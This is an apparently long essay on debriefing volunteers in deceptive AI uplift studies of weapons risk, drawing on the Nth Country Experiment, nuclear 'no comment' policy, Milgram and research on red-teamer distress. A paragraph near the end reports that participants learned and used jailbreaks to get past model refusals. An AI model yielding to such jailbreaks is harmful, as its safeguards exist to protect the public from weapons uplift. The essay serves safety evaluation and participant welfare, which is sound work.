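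The experiment is relevant because the physicists spent about three years on a problem whose solution their own laboratory could judge, while the people overseeing them had to avoid hinting at how they were doing. It offers no guidance on how to reveal a deception, because the laboratory did not deceive the physicists, who knew what the experiment was for. They held security clearances because US law would treat anything they designed as secret from the moment they created it.

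The physicists could communicate with the committee that monitored them only in writing. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, explained that this was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A hint from an expert would have spoiled a test of what people could do without one. Debriefing volunteers entirely in writing after an uplift study would likewise keep staff from revealing through their reactions which answers were correct, but it would be a mistake because nobody would see if the volunteers were upset. A debriefer who doesn't know the scores gives most of the same protection and can still meet them in person.

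Dobson and Selden later toured government agencies to present their work. Frank introduced the briefings by saying that the designers had used only unclassified sources and that the experiment had been a success. All other details were classified. Because the experiment had produced only one final design, calling it a success came close to a verdict on that design, even though the statement described the study as a whole. In a study with 40 people in each arm, an average reveals little about any one person's answers. If a study has only one team or one question, the overall result may be as revealing as a mark on an individual answer, and researchers should treat it as one.

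The designers learned how their design had done only after their final briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them informally that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang" and compared it to the Hiroshima bomb. The tour lasted until the summer of 1968, so they may have waited as long as 18 months after finishing their draft, although they could have guessed earlier from Frank's introductions. They had clearances, so his remark was probably not a breach. But a researcher who runs into a former volunteer a year after an uplift study could casually make a similar remark. The debriefing plan should therefore remind staff that the rule still applies after the study ends.

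It is unclear whether Frank's verdict was right. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) pointed out that government reviewers had blacked out nearly everything in the report that would settle the matter. In the parts still legible, two experts from the laboratory wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the designers' figures, and that confidence in the predicted force of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the designers expected the weapon to work as planned. He concluded that the design may have been a success, but that there was no evidence of it. The best support he could find was Frank's remark, as Dobson remembered it decades later.

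The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 make it somewhat more likely that the experiment succeeded. They include a State Department notice describing the design as "workable" and Frank's statement that the experiment had succeeded. But these are brief official descriptions, and outsiders still can't check the technical assessment behind them.

Outsiders can't check whether the design in the Nth Country Experiment was practical because the reviewers withheld their findings. Burr (2003) concluded in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* that they apparently wanted to avoid making anyone more confident that they could develop a weapon themselves. The reviewers also withheld the list of publications that the designers had read. A reader could probably have found many of these in a library, but the list would have shown which ones to look for.

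A few confirmed answers don't amount to a weapon, but these cases help show why they could still matter. Frank said in the briefings that many people after the war believed a few pieces of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country, but he thought most technical people would regard understanding as much harder to transfer. But Wellerstein gathers that the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon today is being confident that it will work as expected, and confirmation provides confidence. Confirmed answers would therefore do little for a volunteer with no relevant skills, but could spare someone who already has the skills a good deal of time and doubt, even if that person hears the answers second-hand.

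### How "no comment" works

US nuclear agencies have long had a practice for avoiding accidental confirmation of secrets. Wellerstein (2015), in *H-bomb headaches*, traces it to one of the earliest decisions of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the country's nuclear programme after the Second World War. The commission generally declined to comment when outsiders speculated about secret subjects, partly because confirming a correct guess would in effect reveal the secret.

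The same words can also reveal more when they come from an insider. In 1950, *Scientific American* ran articles about the hydrogen bomb by two physicists, Louis Ridenour, who had no connection with weapons work, and Hans Bethe, who was closely involved in it. The Atomic Energy Commission had several passages removed from Bethe's article, including basic information that Ridenour had published a month earlier. Ridenour could only guess, but readers might take the same statement from Bethe as a report of what the secret research had found. Similarly, a volunteer in an uplift study who tells a friend "I think the third answer was right" is only guessing, but a researcher with the answer key who agrees with her confirms that the answer was correct.

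The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would allow an unauthorised person to locate secret information, or to confirm that it is secret or technically accurate. For example, employees may collect public articles on a sensitive subject, but they may not collect only the ones that contain secret information. The department also notes that deleting a document from a computer can draw attention to it. Seizing one volunteer's notes would likewise draw attention to them, which is another reason to collect everybody's.

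The department's policy is still close to current law. The federal regulation *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (eCFR) forbids people with access to secret nuclear information from confirming or expanding on its accuracy when they see it in print.

Training slides from the Department of Energy (2014) show how refusing to comment can go wrong. Someone asks an employee whether there are nuclear weapons in each of three countries. The employee replies "No", "No" and "No comment", and the third reply gives the answer away. The department recommends using the same kind of reply for a whole subject, such as "We do not comment on this type of information." For the invented study, this means refusing to discuss any of the answers, even those that would be harmless to discuss.

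The slides also count dismissive remarks as comments on accuracy, such as "I hope terrorists read that article, because the design was a joke." A researcher makes the same mistake if she comforts a volunteer by saying the volunteer's answers were useless. This form of the mistake is much more likely because the researcher means it kindly.

Researchers shouldn't copy the department's suggestion, in the slides, that employees deflect questions from friends with replies such as "I never really thought about it". Such a reply may be untrue, and a researcher who has already deceived her volunteers shouldn't risk misleading them again. The formal replies are more suitable, as is the department's advice to set ground rules before anyone asks a question. A debriefer might begin: "I won't be able to discuss whether any answer was right. I don't know myself, and nobody on the team will tell you either,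 whatever you wrote." This is honest as long as the debriefer hasn't seen the scores and the team keeps to it except where the safety exception applies, which she should also mention.

The department has its own exception for cases where safety, the environment or public health is at stake. It may then need to discuss secret information that has appeared in public, but it must follow separate procedures to confirm that information officially. An uplift team can similarly decide in advance who may correct a dangerous error, so that the debriefer doesn't have to decide alone.

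### The *Progressive* case

In 1979, the US government's attempt to stop a magazine article showed how an official reaction can confirm a guess. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, had commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy and nuclear weapons. Morland had no security clearance and used public sources and interviews to piece together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. According to an encyclopedia entry, *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the magazine's managing editor then sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy.

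If the department had replied "no comment", Morland would have had only a plausible theory. Instead, it tried to persuade the magazine not to publish, and then went to court. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. The magazine argued that other publications had already revealed the secret, so he had to explain why Morland's article was different. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) justified the secrecy by describing the other articles as speculative or too general and finding that only Morland's contained a "comprehensive, accurate and detailed analysis", which showed readers how reliable each account was.

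The ruling in the law reports contains this assessment, although the First Amendment encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University describes Warren's opinion on the magazine's request as classified and reports that the defendants could not get permission to read it. The lawsuit had already indicated much of the assessment. In April, scientists at a government laboratory had complained to a senator that the government had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's account was substantially correct, and that nobody could otherwise have deduced this from unclassified information. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, and Morland's article appeared in November. It became the standard description of the hydrogen bomb, "apparently validated by the government's interest in the case", as Wellerstein puts it.

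The parallel is imperfect, because the department faced imminent publication and may have felt that silence was too risky. But uplift researchers share Warren's difficulty. They should tell volunteers that they are withholding the answers and why, and a careless reason can reveal what they are trying to withhold. If a researcher says, "We can't discuss your third answer because it could help someone build a weapon," the volunteer learns that her third answer was right. The researcher can avoid this by giving an honest reason that applies to every answer, such as "We aren't discussing any answers, because some of the information in this study could help someone cause harm."

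Researchers also need to be careful if a volunteer threatens to post her answers online unless they tell her whether the answers are dangerous. If they react with alarm to some answers and indifference to others, anyone watching can tell which ones are dangerous. It is better to decide beforehand how to respond to such a threat, and to respond the same way to a volunteer whose answers were all wrong.

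### Why better models make this harder

Real models could soon succeed more often than the invented model's 70%. If the working model were right 95% of the time and the other assumptions stayed the same, a volunteer who learned that she had used it would have a 77% chance of holding five right answers, instead of 17%. About 31 of the 40 people in the working arm would have all five, up from about seven.

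This changes which disclosures matter most. With the weaker model, a volunteer who learns that her tool worked still has a set of answers that probably contains a mistake, and she needs each answer marked to find it. With the stronger model, learning that her tool worked gives her most of the information that marks would. If she hears only that half the tools were shams, the chance that her whole set is right stays at about 39%. Withholding which arm she was in therefore protects much more than it did with the weaker model. So does withholding the model's name, since a volunteer who knows she used a leading system can make a good guess at its accuracy.

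Better models might also make confirmation less valuable, because participants could ask another AI to check their answers afterward, provided that public systems will discuss the topic. If a study uses a model that answers questions the public version would refuse, like the research version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its experts, the researchers may be participants' easiest source of confirmation.

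Researchers should therefore test the model alone on the study's questions before recruiting anyone, and give the results to the board and its security adviser in confidence. The board can then use the model's real success rate in the calculation above to work out what arm-level disclosure would reveal. A laboratory that runs the same study on several models should repeat the calculation for each one, because a debriefing that was safe for one model could confirm most of the next model's outputs.

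## Relieving distress without saying whether a plan would have worked

A volunteer can believe everything in the debriefing and still go home upset, especially when she learns that her session was about weapons. A bystander experiment, *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, had a similar problem because participants thought they were helping to judge whether a studio suited social events such as campus parties, while actors around them portrayed cues of sexual assault. Researchers who must reveal such a purpose should expect some distress and plan for it.

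### What may upset volunteers

Some volunteers will be upset mainly because they were fooled. Greene and colleagues note that people who feel foolish or betrayed when they learn of a deception may lose trust in science. Someone who used the sham tool may feel more foolish or betrayed than most, particularly if she told the researcher how helpful it was.

Other participants will be more upset by the work they did than by the deception. They would never have agreed to help with weapons planning, and they now learn that they spent a whole session doing it. They can feel guilty even though they had no way of knowing.

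A volunteer may also be disturbed that she found the questions easy or absorbing, and wonder what kind of person that makes her. Research ethicists call such unwelcome self-knowledge "inflicted insight". Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* describes it as feeling forced to know something about oneself that one might not want to know, and lists it separately from shame, guilt and the feeling of being manipulated.

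Participants can become aware of unflattering behaviour that they showed during an experiment. This inflicted insight is hard to treat because it may be accurate. A researcher can tell a volunteer that five questions don't measure her ability, but can't truthfully tell her that she didn't enjoy the session if she did. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Desensitizing* gives such insight as a reason why efforts to restore people's well-being don't always succeed.

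Finally, a volunteer may be frightened, again without holding a false belief that the debriefing could correct. She may never have connected AI with weapons before the study, and she now knows that some researchers are worried enough about the connection to test it.

The debriefer should ask what is bothering a volunteer before trying to comfort her, because an apology might help someone who feels tricked but would do little for someone who is frightened.

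### Milgram's survey

Milgram's follow-up survey is probably the best-known evidence that people get over an upsetting deception. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 84% of his participants said they were glad to have taken part, and only about 1% regretted it. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 64% said the experiment hadn't bothered them at all once it was over, which means more than a third didn't say so.

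Milgram sent the questionnaire to 800 people, and The Independent reports that 659 responded. If 1% of those regretted taking part, that is about seven people. If one in ten of the 141 who didn't reply also regretted it, the total would be about 21. People who are angry with a researcher may well ignore his letters, so the missing replies leave a gap in the evidence.

The timing of the survey is a bigger problem. Gina Perry, a writer who spent four years studying the Milgram archive and interviewing former participants, found that his debriefings were much less thorough than he had claimed. *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) summarises her findings: about three-quarters of the participants, roughly 600 people, left the laboratory believing that they had shocked a man. Most learned the full story almost a year later, from a report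 that Milgram sent with the questionnaire, so some of the gladness in the survey may have been relief. One participant told Perry about checking the death notices in the local newspaper for at least two weeks, according to Truthdig's *Beyond the Shock Machine*.

The figure of 600 may overstate how many people went home worried, because Perry also concluded that only about half of the participants had fully believed in the shocks. Historians disagree about how much Milgram was to blame. Perry argues in *Deception and Illusion in Milgram's Accounts of the Obedience Experiments* (2013) that Milgram shaped his published accounts to present a particular view of his ethical practices, and Ian Nicholson has accused him of deliberately misrepresenting what he did. Russell is less critical in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (2024), saying that the experimenter at least occasionally skipped the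 debriefing without Milgram's knowledge.

Even if most participants were happy, their happiness doesn't clearly vindicate the debriefing. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues argue in *'Happy to have been of service'* that the participants' happiness needs more explanation than their lack of distress. Haslam told reporters that the main reason they weren't distressed seems to be that they didn't think they had done anything wrong. But Milgram's report had just explained to them why the deception was necessary. A British Psychological Society article similarly objects that the survey answers were delayed justifications that the debriefing had influenced.

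The survey is weak evidence of how volunteers would feel after an uplift study, because they wouldn't have the relief of learning that they had hurt nobody. The criticism of Milgram's debriefings is more relevant to such a study. A team that says it debriefed everyone should be able to show a reviewer when each conversation took place, who led it and how long it lasted.

### How well desensitizing works

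In his 1976 review of desensitizing, David Holmes described two main methods. Researchers can attribute participants' behaviour to the situation instead of their character, or tell them that their behaviour or feelings were not unusual. Holmes thought debriefing could work if researchers did it well. Later evidence is mixed, and the more rigorous studies are generally less encouraging.

For *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (1983), Smith and Richardson gave questionnaires to 464 students who had taken part in psychology experiments that term. Students who had been deceived rated the experience more positively than the others did. Among students who felt that an experiment had harmed them, an effective debriefing "seemed to eliminate" the negative effects.

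The survey is a good reason to debrief carefully, but it can't show that a careful debriefing will remove someone's distress, because these students weren't randomly assigned to good or bad debriefings. Students who had recovered may have remembered the debriefing more kindly, and researchers who used deception may have taken more care to explain it.

Miketta's 2018 doctoral thesis, *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, provides a stricter test. In five of its experiments, students received false feedback suggesting that they were unintelligent, or that other people found them unattractive and hard to like. Some learned the truth before the researchers measured how they felt, and others only afterwards.

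Four of these experiments measured well-being. Students who had received the bad feedback and hadn't yet learned the truth scored 0.65 standard deviations lower than a comparison group. Among those who had read a debriefing, the gap was still 0.55. In a direct comparison of criticised students, those who had read the debriefing scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, which is a small benefit.

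Spoken debriefing didn't clearly relieve distress more than written debriefing. In one experiment, 123 students took what they thought was an intelligence test, and most of them got very difficult questions. Mood averaged 4.05 out of 5 in the group that had an easier task, and 3.56 among students who had failed and not yet heard the truth. It was 3.72 after a written debriefing, 3.61 after a spoken one, and 3.65 after a written one followed by a self-affirming essay. None of the three debriefed groups differed significantly from the students who hadn't heard the truth, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The spoken debriefing was the written text delivered aloud, with one standard question at the end, so the result doesn't show that a real conversation wouldn't help.

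The effects also lasted after the students went home. In four of the five experiments, Miketta contacted them again, typically a day or more later, and found a gap of 1.00 standard deviations between those who had received bad feedback and those who hadn't. This gap probably exaggerates the lasting harm, because the questions also covered how much students liked the study and the experimenter, and some of the comparison students had received flattering feedback.

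*When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) found much the same with social exclusion. Its two experiments, with 85 and 92 students, used an online ball game in which a computer script played the other "players" and stopped throwing the ball to some students. In the first experiment, excluded students' positive mood was 0.75 standard deviations lower than that of included students before a debriefing and 0.70 lower after one. Every student had ticked a statement confirming that they fully understood that no real people had excluded them. So a volunteer who fully understands the deception may still feel bad about it, and the comprehension questions in an earlier section don't measure how she feels.

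The results of these experiments probably apply best to people who felt stupid after using the sham. They apply less well to guilt, because the students had done nothing they might be ashamed of. The closest evidence on frightening knowledge comes from another experiment in Miketta's thesis, which involved no deception. Participants watched very disturbing film clips and could then discuss the experience with the experimenter. After 20 days, their symptoms of post-traumatic stress had fallen a great deal but hadn't fully disappeared. The passage of time may explain much of the improvement.

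Teaching participants to recognise and deal with deceptive practices looks promising for those who mainly feel fooled. *Debriefing in Deceptive Research* tested an extended debriefing that did this. Participants who received it finished in a better mood than those who received a standard debriefing, and had a higher opinion of psychology experiments. Demonstrating the sham, as suggested earlier, could also serve this purpose.

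### People who test AI for harmful outputs

Red-teamers try to make an AI system produce harmful outputs so that its developer can fix the problem. Some uplift studies resemble this work more than they resemble a fake intelligence test. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming can damage people's mental health, partly because red-teamers help produce the disturbing material instead of only reviewing it. They discuss moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deeply held beliefs.

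Pendse and colleagues reason from the experience of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and from earlier accounts by red-teamers, rather than from new data. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Some red-teamers describe nightmares, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt, but those who took part in a study at Anthropic felt positively about their tasks.

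Pendse and colleagues cite a finding that is particularly relevant to inflicted insight. Zhang's team found that the better red-teamers were at the work, the worse they felt about themselves. If this also happens in uplift studies, the volunteers who did best may most need comfort, and they are also the ones a researcher can least honestly reassure by saying they did badly.

Knowing that nobody is in danger may not prevent distress either. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment in which participants knew that the person receiving the shocks wasn't real but still showed signs of stress. The response was weaker but still measurable when the character communicated only by text. Most uplift studies also use text, so they may cause less distress than tasks with images or sound.

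Red-teamers usually know what their work involves and may do it for months. A volunteer in the invented study spends one session answering questions that look ordinary, so her exposure is much smaller, but she never agreed to it. Participants who are openly asked to imagine themselves as attackers are more like red-teamers. Researchers could help them with "de-roling", a practice from the theatre in which actors use deliberate routines to separate themselves from a character they have just played. De-roling makes little sense for someone who thought she was testing a study assistant, because she never played a role.

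### Why "your plan would have failed" is the wrong comfort

Telling a volunteer who feels guilty or frightened that her plan would never have worked, as a debriefer will probably want to do, breaks the rule against letting anything in the debriefing depend on whether an output was right, because it is a technical verdict on her answers. It may also be untrue for some people, since about seven of the 40 who used the working model would have had all five answers right. Five right answers are not enough to make a weapon, but a researcher who told these people that their work was worthless would be either lying or guessing.

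Telling only the volunteers whose answers were wrong that their plans would have failed would reveal that the others' answers were right. A debriefer who hasn't seen the scores can't honestly tell any volunteer that their plan would have failed.

Even if the board allows debriefers to tell participants which arm they were in, sham users and those who had the working model should hear the same reassurance, because neither group knew what the questions were for. Telling a sham user, "So you see, there was nothing to worry about," implies that she is innocent because her tool was bad, and that a volunteer with the working model does have something to worry about.

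The debriefer therefore needs comforts that would be equally true for a volunteer with five right answers and a volunteer with none.

| Possible comfort | When it is true | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Your plan would have failed." | Not for everyone | Whether the answers were right |
| "Today's questions don't add up to a usable procedure." | Only if the researchers chose them that way | Something about how the questions fit together, so the security adviser should approve it |
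| "We are responsible for this, and you aren't." | Always, for the decision to hide the purpose | Nothing |
| "We chose the questions and hid what they were for." | Always, in the invented study | Nothing |
| "Many people told us they found the questions interesting." | Only if they did | Nothing, as long as it doesn't mention how well people did |

Taking responsibility is the safest of these and probably the most important, but it can be misused. Milgram noticed that when the experimenter told participants during the experiment that he was responsible, their strain eased, which helped them continue giving shocks. In a debriefing, the same assurance shouldn't keep a volunteer from objecting. After giving it, the debriefer can ask whether the volunteer wants to complain or withdraw her data.

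The design of the study explains a lot about what volunteers did, but the debriefer shouldn't claim that it explains everything. "Anyone would have done the same" may be false, since some people may have held back. If a volunteer says she guessed that the questions concerned weapons and carried on, "you couldn't have known" is false. It is better to tell her that the researchers chose the questions, gave an innocent reason for them and asked her to do her best. She can then judge how far this explains her behaviour.

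A debriefer needs evidence before telling a volunteer that others felt the same. Researchers can collect it by asking everyone, before revealing the deception, how absorbing they found the session. If 84 of 120 volunteers found it absorbing, the debriefer can truthfully say that seven in ten did. This figure won't be available for the first few volunteers, but a pilot study could supply one. The debriefer should offer this reassurance only for common reactions, because an accurate number wouldn't comfort a volunteer who was alone in finding the session funny.

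Volunteers may also want to know that the study did some good. Pendse and colleagues suggest helping red-teamers see their work as protecting people. A debriefer can explain that the study was meant to find out whether AI creates a danger, and can say who will receive the results. But volunteers didn't choose this cause, so they shouldn't feel pressured to be proud of it. The debriefer also shouldn't calm a frightened volunteer by saying that AI didn't help, unless that is true and the researchers are ready to announce it.

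Suppose a volunteer says, "I was good at it. What does that make me? And would it have worked?" The debriefer might reply, "I don't know whether your answers were right, and nobody on the team will tell you. I realise that's hard to hear. But I know you thought you were testing a study assistant, and that we let you think so. Being interested in a puzzle doesn't mean you'd want to hurt anyone. What has been going through your mind since I told you?" The debriefer doesn't say whether it would have worked, but takes her question seriously and gives her a chance to keep talking.

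### The conversation and the people who can help

The debriefing should be a private conversation, because volunteers in a group may compare answers and may be less willing to admit that they enjoyed the session. The drawback is that they may not learn that other people had similar feelings, as actors often do when they discuss a difficult role in a group.

The debriefer needs training in recognising distress and in kindly declining to say whether a plan would have worked. A colleague can help with rehearsal by playing an upset volunteer who keeps asking whether her answers were right. The team also needs to leave enough time. Miketta reports that Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith, who wrote a well-known guide to experimental methods in 1968, thought a debriefing should ideally last longer than the experiment itself. Few teams will manage this, but ten minutes is clearly too short for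 someone who has just learned that she worked on weapons questions. Jarrett describes a proposal that researchers should also use the debriefing to learn how participants saw the task. Asking about this is a natural way to find out what troubled them.

Each volunteer should leave with the name and number of someone she can contact later. In their exclusion experiments, Miketta and Friese gave participants the details of a trained psychologist. In an uplift study, the security adviser should also clear the contact to discuss the study's content, because a volunteer may be unable to explain what frightened her without describing a question. The contact shouldn't see the answer key. Ideally, the contact had no part in the deception, since some volunteers won't want to confide in the people who misled them. There should be a deputy in case the contact leaves.

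Confidentiality can make distress worse if volunteers think they aren't allowed to talk about the study at all. Pendse and colleagues point out that agreements covering what red-teamers discover may not cover how they feel. Researchers can tell volunteers, "You can tell anyone that we deceived you, what the study was for and how you feel about it. Please don't repeat the questions or the answers." If researchers ask volunteers to protect the cover story for a few weeks, they should still let them tell a doctor or therapist straight away.

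Most volunteers who need more help can get it from their own doctor or therapist, who doesn't need to know what the questions were. If a volunteer keeps thinking about a particular detail and needs to discuss it, the contact can refer her, at the study's expense, to a counsellor the adviser has cleared. The referral letter should describe her symptoms and say that the study deceived her and concerned weapons, but it should not describe the tasks. If she might harm herself, the debriefer should get emergency help immediately and deal with confidentiality afterwards.

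### Contacting people again after some weeks

A volunteer who seems fine at the end of the session may feel worse later, after she has had time to think or has read a news story about AI and weapons. Researchers should contact everyone again about four weeks later. They can ask about sleep, unwanted thoughts about the study, and whether the volunteer has avoided anything or sought help because of it. General questions about well-being before the session would make the later answers easier to interpret, since some people will already have been sleeping badly.

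Comparing the arms can't replace these earlier answers. It could show that the sham upset people more than the working tool did, but the researchers hid the study's purpose from all 120 volunteers, so no arm shows how people would have felt without that deception.

The team should also decide beforehand what counts as serious harm, such as needing treatment or missing work because of the study. Suppose all 120 people reply and none reports anything of the kind. The true rate could still be well above zero. If each volunteer independently has a chance r of serious harm, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − r)¹²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

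(1 − r)¹²⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / 120 = 2.5%

At that rate, about three people in every 120 would suffer serious harm on average, but a study of this size would still find no cases about one time in 20.

The limit rises to about 3.3% if only 90 people reply, and even this assumes that the 30 missing volunteers are no worse off than the others, which is doubtful if distress makes people avoid the researchers' messages. If the questions detect only half of the cases of serious harm, the limit for 120 replies rises to about 5%. Finding no cases among the 40 people who used the sham rules out only rates above about 7.5%.

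Researchers who have had no complaints should report the number of people they reached and the upper limit on the rate of harm, instead of writing that the study caused no harm. A single team can't do much better, because lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 replies. But laboratories that run these studies repeatedly could ask the same questions each time and combine the answers. Ten studies with 120 replies each and no cases of harm would lower the limit to about 0.25%, if the studies were similar enough to pool.

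## Handling hazardous knowledge that participants keep

After the last debriefing, researchers may have every notebook, login and device back, but volunteers will still remember some of what they read. Researchers can limit how much hazardous information volunteers see, mostly through decisions they make before the first session, and they can influence what volunteers do with what they remember.

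### What people forget and what they keep

How dangerous a memory is depends partly on the kind of knowledge it contains. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, use "explicit knowledge" for anything that people can put into words or symbols, which lets them store and copy it without meeting each other. Tacit knowledge is what people haven't put into words and perhaps can't, such as a feel for when an experiment is going wrong.

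A volunteer in the invented study takes home explicit facts and may also take home some judgement about which facts matter. She won't pick up much hands-on skill from a screen, because that takes practice. Someone who reads ten articles on a subject may not know which details an attacker would need, but a volunteer who learns in the debriefing that researchers chose five questions for their relevance to weapons has a shortlist. Researchers can weaken this hint by mixing the five questions with ten harmless ones and saying that many of the questions were irrelevant, although this makes the session longer.

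A volunteer who thinks she has forgotten everything she learned could still relearn it faster than someone who never knew it. In experiments published in 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed how long he took to relearn them. He needed about a third less time than he had originally taken when he relearned them a day later, and about a fifth less after a month. He tested only himself, and a volunteer who understood an answer would probably remember more of it than he did of his syllables.

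Asking people to forget doesn't help much. In experiments on "directed forgetting", psychologists give people a list of words, tell them to forget it, and then give them a second list. They later recall fewer words from the first list than people told to remember both, but they usually recognise the words about as well when they see them again. A participant who tries to forget an answer might therefore still recognise it in print. Trying not to think about something can also make people think about it more. When Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students in 1987 not to think about a white bear, the thought kept returning, and those students later thought about the bear more than students who hadn't tried to suppress it. Debriefers shouldn't tell participants to put the answers out of their minds.

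Skill is harder to acquire and pass on than facts. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented", because anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them, even with the documents. According to a related article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse.

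Participants in studies completed on a screen leave with facts that are of limited use without skill, which is fairly reassuring. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, think that in biology, too, skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, argue that language models may be making specialised expertise and tacit knowledge less of an obstacle, though they tested only digital tasks and call the effect in real laboratories an open question. A later model might help a volunteer use a fact that she can't use today, so risk assessors shouldn't assume that her lack of skill will protect people indefinitely.

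Laboratory studies leave participants with more skill. In the Active Site trial, 53 people in the LLM arm and 42 in the internet arm succeeded at one of the main laboratory tasks after starting with little or no laboratory experience. They learned an ordinary technique that students also learn, which isn't alarming in itself, but collecting their notes would recover only part of what they gained.

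Participants may also learn how to get an AI to answer questions it is supposed to refuse. OpenAI taught its participants about common "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and students with the standard model spent a noticeable amount of time trying to bypass its safeguards. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A jailbreak that works on one question may work on many others, including questions the researchers never chose. Because a jailbreak, unlike a fact, can stop working, researchers should send every successful one to the model's developer before the study ends, so that the developer can try to block it.

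### Protection before and during the session

Nearly all the precautions OpenAI reports come before or during the session. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks and had everyone sign a non-disclosure agreement. Background checks can't identify offenders who have never been caught. In confidentiality training, OpenAI told participants not to discuss the content of the evaluation, post it online or save what they produced.

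Participants then worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The experts, some of whom used the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, worked at a secure site without their phones. The company provided the models only through a secure connection and only during the experiment. Each of the five tasks involved a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon.

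This task design protects against what participants remember better than anything researchers can do when participants leave, because it still works if someone remembers every answer and tells a friend. It also works if two participants compare notes, since both had the same five unrelated tasks. Splitting one dangerous procedure into five pieces and giving each piece to a different participant would be much weaker, because the five could reassemble the procedure.

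OpenAI also limited the number of participants because every repetition exposes a new group, and other developers run such studies too. If one volunteer in 10,000 would misuse what she learned (an invented rate), a study of 100 people has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Twenty studies of that size, with 2,000 different people, have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). A developer that tests every new model should therefore consider the total across all its studies. However, small samples make effects harder to detect, and OpenAI acknowledges that with 100 people it could detect only very large ones.

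In the Active Site trial, participants used the study's own laptops and phones, and only during study hours. The researchers recorded their activity with tracking software, blocked email and messaging, and banned them from studying related topics at home. That ban relied on honesty, and four of the 76 people in the internet arm later reported some use of AI tools for the study, which was also against the rules. The laboratory tasks used harmless or low-risk materials and didn't lead from one to the next, which makes the knowledge participants keep safer. Hong and colleagues accept that this made the trial less realistic, because nobody had to combine the steps into a complete piece of work. The results are therefore harder to apply to a real attacker.

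In the laboratory pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten existing employees attempted a common procedure that the researchers judged a reasonable stand-in for something a malicious person might find useful. The researchers kept the participants apart and watched them for safety. They recommend using no hazardous materials, and none that a likely mistake could make hazardous.

Recruiting staff as participants makes them easier to trace and may mean that workplace rules already bind them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it also makes a sample less representative, as does recruiting people with security clearances, who may know far more about the subject than most attackers. Because coworkers know each other, they may help each other with the tasks and could be more likely to discuss the answers afterwards, so a team that recruits from one office should expect some discussion.

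Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, gave 57 people digital biology tasks lasting up to 13 hours. Participants agreed not to share the test questions outside the study. They took notes in a new online document for each task and uploaded a copy at the end. The platform logged most of their questions to the AI, and participants exported the reports it didn't log. The staff who collected the data didn't have the answers to the unpublished questions, so they couldn't accidentally confirm one.

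| Study | Who could take part | Confidentiality terms reported | What happened at the end, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check | Non-disclosure agreement and training | Nothing reported |
| Hong and colleagues | Adults with little laboratory experience who accepted the study rules | None in the main paper | Exit survey, with last follow-up on the final day |
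| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work | None in the methods section | Nothing in the methods section |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who described backgrounds outside biology | Agreement not to share the questions | Uploaded notes and a written reflection after each task |

None of these papers describes deleting participants' own copies, reminding participants of their duties as they left, or contacting them later about what they remembered. Uploading a copy of a document doesn't remove the original, for example, and Zhang and colleagues don't report who owned the accounts or what happened to them afterwards. Some teams may have taken all of these steps without reporting them, but readers can't use these papers as models for an exit procedure.

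Participants choose what to ask the AI, so they may also learn things that the researchers never planned to reveal. This matters most when a model has weaker safeguards, as in OpenAI's expert group and the Active Site trial. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends assessing information hazards while planning a project, by its midpoint and at the end. The framework is meant for decisions about publishing results, but a team could apply the same schedule to what participants have seen. At the midpoint, the security adviser could read a sample of conversations and stop a question that was drawing out more than expected.

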